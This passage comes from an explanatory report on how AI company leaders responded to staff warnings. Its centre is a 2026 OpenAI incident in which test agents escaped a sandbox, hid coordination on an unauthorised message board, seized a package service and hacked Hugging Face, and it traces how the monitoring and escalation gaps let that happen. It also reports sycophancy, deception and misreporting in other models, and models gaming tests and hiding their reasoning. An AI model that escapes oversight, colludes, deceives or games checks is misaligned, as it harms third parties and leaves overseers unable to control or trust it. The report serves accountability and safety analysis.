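One company did remember overruling an engineer. A customer that made pleasure-boat engines wanted a cheaper part, which would wear out quickly if the engine ran at full power for long. The engineer in charge advised against making it. His superior went ahead because he thought the part endangered no one and pleasure boats never run at full power long enough to matter, and he made the customer accept legal responsibility in writing. A few years later the customer sold the business to a firm that put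 the engine in towboats, where the part failed after a few hundred hours. Staff in several departments told Davis's team this story as a lesson in what not to do, and none asked whether the profit had been worth the risk. The decision may have been a mistake, but they were judging it after a change of owner that nobody had predicted.

The ten companies were probably better than average. The researchers approached only firms where they had a contact, and the firms chose who would speak to them. The interviewees were also describing their own conduct. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that engineers and managers are bound to misunderstand each other, or that managers routinely dismiss technical advice.

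### Counting the warnings

Davis did not count warnings or find out which ones were right. Neither did Sarens and Nuijten, whose auditors chose cases in which a manager had resisted them. To find out how often leaders are wrong to set a warning aside, researchers would have to follow a set of controls from before anyone knew the outcome. For each control they would need to record:

- every warning, on the day someone gave it, with the giver's estimate of the chance of a fault
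- the version that each person above received, and that person's estimate before and after
- the decision, the reason for it, and what the precaution cost or would have cost
- the true condition of the control, as found by an inspector who did not know about the warning

Inspectors have to check a control before anyone repairs it, because otherwise a correct warning that led to a quick repair would look like a false alarm. They also have to examine some controls that nobody had warned about, to find the faults that people missed or kept to themselves. Waiting for accidents instead would take too long. If only one broken control in 50 ever caused harm, the 1,000 controls in the example would produce a single accident.

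With such a record, researchers could group warnings by the estimates leaders made after hearing them. If leaders put the chance of a fault at 5% and inspectors found 17% of those controls broken, the leaders were underestimating the risk. Their estimates from before the warnings would show whether they had discounted the warnings or were overconfident from the start.

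## What happened to the warnings at OpenAI before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI models escaped their sandbox during an OpenAI hacking test, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until about a week later.

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in the weeks before the incident. This is known mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gives dates but no names. Other employees told journalists anonymously that they had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring such tests properly. The report describes leaders who did not know about the danger, while these employees describe executives who heard a warning and went ahead.

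### From the first sighting to the break-in

On 12 May, an agent left other agents a note in the service that supplied their software packages, and others soon began doing the same. The table lists what happened next, according to OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report does not say |
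| 27 June | A security tool picked up scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | The package service broke down under the agents' heavy use, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they had found |
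| 7 July | Nothing new | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Nothing, although agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | The security tool raised another alert, and the next day responders found signs of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

In late May, 46 days before the break-in, a team at OpenAI saw that the company's models were reaching the internet. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew this at the time, but it would be more exact to say that one team knew. OpenAI's report does not name the team or say whom the team told.

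The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He writes that staff saw the message board more than once and decided not to interfere, stop work or tell anyone above them. But the report doesn't record a decision to keep quiet. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, or assumed that another team was already dealing with it. Mowshowitz also complains that the report contains none of the employees' own reasoning, which readers would need to tell these possibilities apart.

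The delay after May may also have affected the training of the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison published from a talk by OpenAI staff. That phrase matches OpenAI's description of the hacking model. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the hacking model, and that training had rewarded it. If OpenAI had closed the message board in May, the model would have had less chance to learn this habit. It might still have learned it, because OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

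On 27 June the on-call staff had an innocent explanation for the alert, since a hacking test is bound to set off alarms meant for hackers. But they had also found the message board, which was not part of the test. Agents had taken control of the package service the evening before and left two new administrator accounts behind. Responders discovered the takeover only when the service broke down eight days later. A closer look on 27 June might have revealed it with little effort. OpenAI does not say how thoroughly the staff investigated.

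The July breakdown got a much stronger response than either of the earlier signs, perhaps because a broken service interrupts everyone's work and a leaking sandbox doesn't. Responders took the service offline the same day. Yet the message board's existence was still "not apparent to leaders" in charge of the response, although responders had identified it on 27 June. So the news stalled between incident responders and their leaders, as well as between a research team and the security staff.

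Rebuilding the service accidentally wiped the message board. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. Leaders who knew agents had been sharing ways out would have had good reason to expect another attempt and to ask whether it was safe to restart the tests.

OpenAI's next actions suggest that it really did not know its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its models were responsible.

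### Three signals in three places

The team in May knew the sandbox leaked because it had seen agents on the internet. It still had to judge how much harm might follow, and so did the people who saw the later signs.

Suppose each group started at a 5% chance of a serious incident, and each sign was as informative as one warning from the engineer in the earlier examples. One sign would justify raising the estimate to 17%, and all three together would justify 77% if they were independent. If stopping the tests is worthwhile only above 20%, three groups with one sign each will all let the tests continue, even though each has weighed its evidence correctly.

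The three real signs were not fully independent, since they all came from agents misusing the same service. But the example shows how a company can fail to react even when nobody discounts a warning. Someone must have the job of putting the signs together, and in early July the natural candidates were the leaders who did not know that the message board existed.

OpenAI's verdict differs slightly between two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says, without conceding a fault, that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response with hindsight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident.

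### The emails to executives

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) that two employees had warned top executives months before the incident. In emails, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full article, which DT Next republished, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

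The executives seem to have overruled the warning rather than ignored it. They answered it and cited a deadline, which is a reason to go ahead whether or not the concern is justified. They may also have thought the danger was small and not said so, in which case they discounted the warning as well.

The reporters saw messages documenting the employees' concerns, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. Executives may have taken steps without telling them. The employees spoke anonymously because they weren't authorized to discuss sensitive matters, and the article does not give their jobs, the dates of the emails, the tests they had in mind or the names of the executives who replied. Outsiders also can't tell whether colleagues who knew the monitoring better had disagreed with them. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

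Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety problems. He said the company had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the article reports, he does not deny that the exchange took place.

The employees seem to have been right on the main point. OpenAI says its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. After the incident, the company replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes such an alert would have given its responders time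 to step in.

The replay was an easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. If the company had switched on monitors in the spring, they would not have had that advantage, but even a much slower alert would have arrived before the break-in. No one outside the company knows whether the employees had asked for monitors of this kind.

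The executives went ahead to save time, but OpenAI lost time anyway. It paused some training, moved staff to security work and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The executives had to decide without knowing the outcome, so these delays don't prove they decided badly. To defend the decision, they would need to show that somebody had weighed the harm from a delay against the likelihood and harm of an escape, and a reply that mentions only the schedule doesn't show that.

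### Older complaints about security

Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article republished by NDTV, that some staff had complained about security since before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had raised their concerns with top leaders and the board. Some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic.

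Most of these complaints were about outsiders gaining access to OpenAI's systems rather than models escaping them. For example, anyone who could see OpenAI's code could also see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. One warning, a 2023 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, reached some board members. Filtering can't explain the lack of action on a complaint that employees took directly to top leaders, though five anonymous accounts don't establish with certainty how clearly the employees put it or what leaders did in response.

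Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, a complaint that bears directly on the Hugging Face incident. Staff often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security holes. OpenAI had written in August that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox involved in the incident. Both statements can be true if the company tested the sandbox once and staff later changed it. The technical report warns that establishing security once is not enough, because small changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap.

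Elana Widmann, another OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls, and that it now regularly reviews its internal tools, but it did not say when those reviews began. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Such a large move would suggest that the programme needed more improvement than Widmann's statement implied.

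Two former employees have made similar criticisms under their own names. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders can't give up speed for security. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency, described a company that fixes problems only after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Neither statement shows what any executive knew about the tests in the spring, but the criticism fits the reply that the anonymous employees say they received.

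Outsiders who reported security holes had mixed experiences too. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, found that his team's report had stalled in OpenAI's official channel. It reached the right engineers only after he directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, all of whom were responsive.

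### Do the accounts conflict?

OpenAI says leaders did not understand what was happening, and the employees say executives knew monitoring was poor. Both can be true, because the statements concern different messages and possibly different people.

The emails were a general warning about a missing control, whereas the signs in May and June were specific evidence that agents had got past existing controls. By the Times's account, the employees wrote months before the incident, and the team first saw the message board only about six weeks before it, so the emails probably did not mention the board. An executive could have read the emails and still not known about the board in July.

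OpenAI's statement about leaders covers only those responsible for detecting and responding to the incident of 5 July. It does not address the managers above the team that saw the agents in May, or what the chief executive or the board knew. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI has not said whether any of the executives who answered the emails were among the leaders its statement covers.

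The accounts would conflict if a message emerged from before 5 July in which someone told those leaders about the board, or if the emails described agents talking to each other or reaching the internet. Neither the company nor the journalists have reported any such evidence.

If both accounts are right, leaders overruled the general warning, and the specific signals were filtered out before reaching them. The first failure made the second more likely, because a company that decides to run tests without monitors will hear about trouble only if someone happens to notice it. Its leaders can then truthfully say they did not know. In this case, people noticed twice before the package service broke down. Better monitoring would have given leaders another source of information, but the news could still have stopped with the on-call staff.

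Executives who had read the emails also had less reason than other leaders to be reassured when no one reported a problem, since people can report few problems with a test that hardly anyone is watching.

### New rules for escalating and stopping

OpenAI's August report promised to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure is meant to settle four things:

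- which behaviours staff must escalate, such as agents trying to get past a boundary or coordinating without permission, and how severe each one is
- how an alert from a monitor or a sighting by an employee gets to the people who have to assess it
- which safety and security teams must take part in the response
- who can decide to pause a test, isolate a system, notify other companies or approve a restart

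Each of these matches a gap in the timeline. In May, the team saw two of the behaviours that would now require escalation. On 27 June the on-call staff advised against stopping, and on 7 July somebody restarted the tests. The report does not say who had the authority to make either decision. A promise to clarify these powers suggests they were unclear.

OpenAI also set time limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced on the night before Challenger's launch. On 27 June responders had traced the alert to real activity, so under the new rule they would have been expected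 to pause the test, provided that somebody had classed the alert as severe.

That condition is a weak point because, if most severe alerts turn out to be harmless, staff with a deadline will be tempted to class the next one as less severe. OpenAI is working on two measures that would rely less on their judgement: a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company, and a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

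Most of these rules deal with warning signs that don't reach executives. They would have done little for the two employees who wrote to executives, because poor monitoring is not an incident and the executives had already received their message. Other changes are more relevant. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in trial-and-error training or in a test. An executive in a hurry would have to break a rule to run such a test without monitoring, whereas in the spring an executive only had to turn down a request.

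According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on these grounds. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders advises management, and a board committee oversees the process. But OpenAI says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If management chooses which decisions the group sees, the group and the board committee still depend on management to tell them when something is wrong.

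The new monitoring has been tested in one real incident. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. In the summer, 40 days had passed between the first sighting and the first decision to take anything offline. The sandbox failed again in September, but this time the alert reached people who could stop the work. One detected escape doesn't show how many others the monitors miss.

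### Evidence that could settle the matter

The outside investigation examined how the models behaved and did not try to find out who at OpenAI knew what. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sighting in late May.

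In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the processes and working habits that had shaped its response to the early signs. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company dismissed three safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the incident.

Government lawyers may learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. The most useful documents would be whatever the team wrote down in late May, the on-call notes from 27 June, the approval to restart the tests on 7 July, and the executives' replies to the two employees. The first three would show how far the specific signals got within the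 company. The replies might show whether the executives doubted the general warning or accepted it but put the deadline first.

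## When have leaders of AI companies acted on staff warnings?

OpenAI's executives went ahead with testing in the spring of 2026 despite the two employees' emails. By August, a month after the Hugging Face incident, the company was delaying its next model because of its own test results, and in September it decided not to release that model's successor. AI companies have disclosed only a few decisions like these, and the cases differ in several ways at once, so they can suggest what makes leaders stop but can't prove it.

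### An update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

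OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before launch, as did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", had said that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, and none of the tests before launch measured it.

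OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and now calls that the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the testers' "vibe checks". The decision was closer to discounting the testers' concerns than to accepting them and launching anyway, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone believed them. OpenAI wrote the account about a week after the launch, when the fault was already known, so hindsight may have made a vague remark look more pointed than it was.

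### Why a good test result beats an expert's unease

One weakness of the user test was that people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In effect, the test measured user approval, which the model had already been partly trained to win.

Suppose leaders start at a 5% chance that an update has a serious fault, and the testers' unease is as informative as one warning from the engineer in the earlier examples. The chance rises to 17%. A good result in a user test should lower that chance only if faulty updates pass less often than sound ones. If leaders assume that 90% of sound updates pass but only 30% of faulty ones do, a pass lowers the chance to 7%. But if flattering updates pass as often as sound ones, the chance stays at 17%. A larger test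 would not have helped, because it would still not have distinguished flattering updates from sound ones.

Numbers also have an advantage in a meeting. A manager can show the results of a user test to people who didn't see it, and everyone knows what would count as a better or worse result. A tester who thinks a model feels off usually can't say how often such feelings have been right, or what evidence would settle it. Boisjoly had the same problem the night before Challenger's launch, when he couldn't quantify his concerns.

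Leaders have some reason to be wary of vague unease, since it is easy to express and may often be mistaken. But the testers' remark only had to justify a closer look, not cancelling the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, so a week's delay to find out what was bothering the testers would probably have done little harm.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence rested on judgement and the user tests looked good.

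### The reviewers who opposed Bard

Google's reviewers gave a clearer warning two years earlier, before the company released Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT, in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the next month that Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed Google's AI products for possible harm, had overruled an assessment by members of her team that Bard was not ready. The New York Times reported that she had removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected mistakes and added risks to the list, and that a group of senior leaders had then approved Bard as a limited experiment.

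If the Times's sources were right, the warning was filtered, and the senior leaders received a softened version. If Gennai was right, they saw a full list of risks and launched anyway, so they either discounted the warning or overruled it. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that reached the senior leaders would show which account is correct.

### Astra and its successor

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its preparedness framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. On 18 August OpenAI said it was also pausing some model work. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety.

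It is less clear what OpenAI's staff had told their leaders. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, describes a lot of concern among researchers, who had apparently found the problem more widespread than they first thought. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, argues that even more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost several senior people, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Shipper and Freedman work outside OpenAI, but if Freedman is right, the staff's ability to leave mattered as well as their arguments.

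OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly, releasing it on 3 September, about three weeks after the slowdown became public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical threshold, but that it would soon release the model broadly and at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI therefore restricted access to part of the model because of the finding, but still launched it.

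Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* describes the model as more deceptive than its predecessor and less open about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and reporting its work to users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

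Holding back a release protects the public only from harms the release would have caused. ITPro points out that most incidents with rogue agents happened during companies' internal testing, and OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra. A company may also decide not to release a model for reasons unrelated to a warning. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release but used heavily for its own coding and other work. The company said it routinely trained exploratory models it did not intend to release.

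### What differed

| Decision | Evidence against release | Evidence or pressure in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | Reviewers' assessment that it could cause harm | ChatGPT was already popular | Google released it as an experiment |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers' sense that it was off | Good test results and happy users | OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days |
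| Astra, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out critical hacking ability | A large advance in capability | OpenAI released it about three weeks later, with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of honesty and of staying within instructions | Less "laziness" | OpenAI did not release it |

One difference is that both decisions to hold back came within about three months of the Hugging Face incident. The incident gave leaders good evidence that their models could do serious harm, and it also meant that ignoring another warning would look much worse. It is impossible to tell from these decisions how much each effect mattered. If leaders held back in large part to avoid embarrassment, they may become less cautious as the memory of the incident fades.

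The burden of proof differed too. OpenAI slowed down on Astra because it couldn't show that the model was below a written threshold. The GPT-4o testers had no such threshold, so in practice they had to show that something was wrong. Setting a threshold in advance also means staff don't have to argue about what counts as dangerous just before a launch.

But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. OpenAI was rewriting its preparedness framework when it slowed Astra, and in February Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause development. Jain's statement doesn't give a figure for the threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. If a later model passes, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the threshold unless the company publishes both the score and the threshold.

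Jain also put her name to the decision, which makes it harder for the company to quietly reverse. But Google also had a named person in charge of reviewing Bard, and Bloomberg reported that she overruled the reviewers. A safety head can block a launch or keep staff warnings from reaching the company's leaders, depending partly on who can overrule the safety head and whether staff have another way to reach those leaders.

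Cost alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-6.1 Astra was fairly cheap to hold back because it was an update to a model that customers already had, but the same was true of the GPT-4o update. In both 2026 cases, leaders acted on test results. None of these cases shows an AI company's leaders stopping a launch on their staff's judgement alone.

### A letter that the leaders signed too

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI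 developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list, made that day, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,290. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The leaders had clearly received this warning, and some of them joined their staff in passing it on to the government.

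### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

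In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, Coxon in effect accused OpenAI of discounting the danger, writing that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon's charge was about "many" people at OpenAI, not all of them, and it doesn't fit the company's chief scientist, Pachocki. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

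Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed much of the other charge. He replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a future superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the risk but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

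Coxon's posts encouraged other staff to speak up. The New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, interviewed a dozen employees of leading AI companies. Six said that workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about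 alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's position had changed somewhat in a month. On 14 August, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Given the timing, staff pressure may have had some effect, but Amodei doesn't mention it among his reasons, and he may have begun the essay before Coxon left. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed itself to only one of the three steps in his plan, which is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The other two depend on agreements between companies and between governments. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access.

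### The split that Axios reported in November

On 24 November Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were divided. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two technical worries. Training by reward can teach models to game their tests and get around restrictions, and models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people checking it. Some staff thought their companies could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

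According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, employees told Axios that executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks" and might choose profits over safety. These are different failures, because an executive who is out of touch lacks information that one who chooses profits over safety already has. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios did not name the employees or include any executive's response to the charge about profits.

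The executives' public statements strongly suggest that they are aware of the danger in general. They could still be unaware that a particular control, such as the monitor on one test, is missing.

Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back a model, even at a cost, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a recent model to strengthen its security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

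### The reasons leaders give for going on

The reason that comes up most often is rivals. Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown*. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If leaders care mainly about avoiding a catastrophe, the problem may be easier than that, as some invented chances of catastrophe show:

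| | Rivals race | Rivals slow down |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | 12% | 9% |
| The company slows down | 15% | 4% |

A careful company reduces the risk by racing if its rivals race, because it then builds some of the most powerful models itself, and by slowing down if they slow down. Slowing is the better choice once the company thinks there is more than about a 38% chance that its rivals will slow too, so good evidence that they are slowing could be enough to end the race. But if the company values the profits from overtaking slower rivals at more than five points of extra risk, it will race whatever they do, and only an enforceable limit will help.

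Critics can dispute the 12% figure because it depends on the company being more careful than its rivals and on its progress not pushing them to go faster. If racing raised the figure to 16%, the company would do better to slow down, even if its rivals didn't. Coxon called the gamble hubristic and thought anyone taking it should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He also objected to a private company making this decision at all.

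Executives also worry that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law, according to the New York Times article. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need the government's support. But in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, state lawmakers called on the companies to work together anyway, because they thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

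China is a harder problem, because American law cannot bind Chinese companies. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump called the proposed slowdown a hoax that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Competition with China is more a reason to limit how long American companies slow down than to rule out a slowdown, since a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead. Amodei thinks the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Coxon went further and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

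The last reason is the good that AI could do. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The New Voice of Ukraine objects that these benefits are still forecasts, whereas harms such as cyberattacks have already begun. Slowing down would also only delay the benefits, though people who died in the meantime would miss them. Amodei wants to slow down despite this.

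Other critics doubt that leaders mean what they say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics see companies' warnings of catastrophe as hypocrisy or marketing, because the same companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI. It adds that the companies see new models before the public does, so they may be describing real progress that nobody else can check. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, considered lobbying a better guide to what companies want, and said OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits even as its leaders called for restraint.

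Leaders' willingness to make sacrifices is also better evidence of how seriously they take warnings than their essays are. OpenAI delayed Astra for about three weeks and paused its most advanced training for 11 days in September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet accepted a delay close to the year or two that Amodei thinks could be decisive.

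## What happens to AI company staff who raise concerns?

A researcher who keeps warning an AI company's leaders about its models may risk a high salary, shares worth millions of dollars and access to those models. Colleagues judge that risk mainly by what has happened to others. Most of the public cases come from OpenAI, which may treat critics worse than its rivals do or may just attract more reporters.

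### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. His 2023 security memo reached some of the company's board members. In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Aschenbrenner gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the memo had described OpenAI's defences against foreign spies as badly inadequate, and that he received a formal warning for sharing it with the board. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything he thought sensitive, and that this was normal practice. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired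 him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

By Aschenbrenner's own account, he sent a document outside the company. The dispute is over whether the company would have fired a less troublesome employee for doing the same.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI also had financial leverage over people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements,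 but its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

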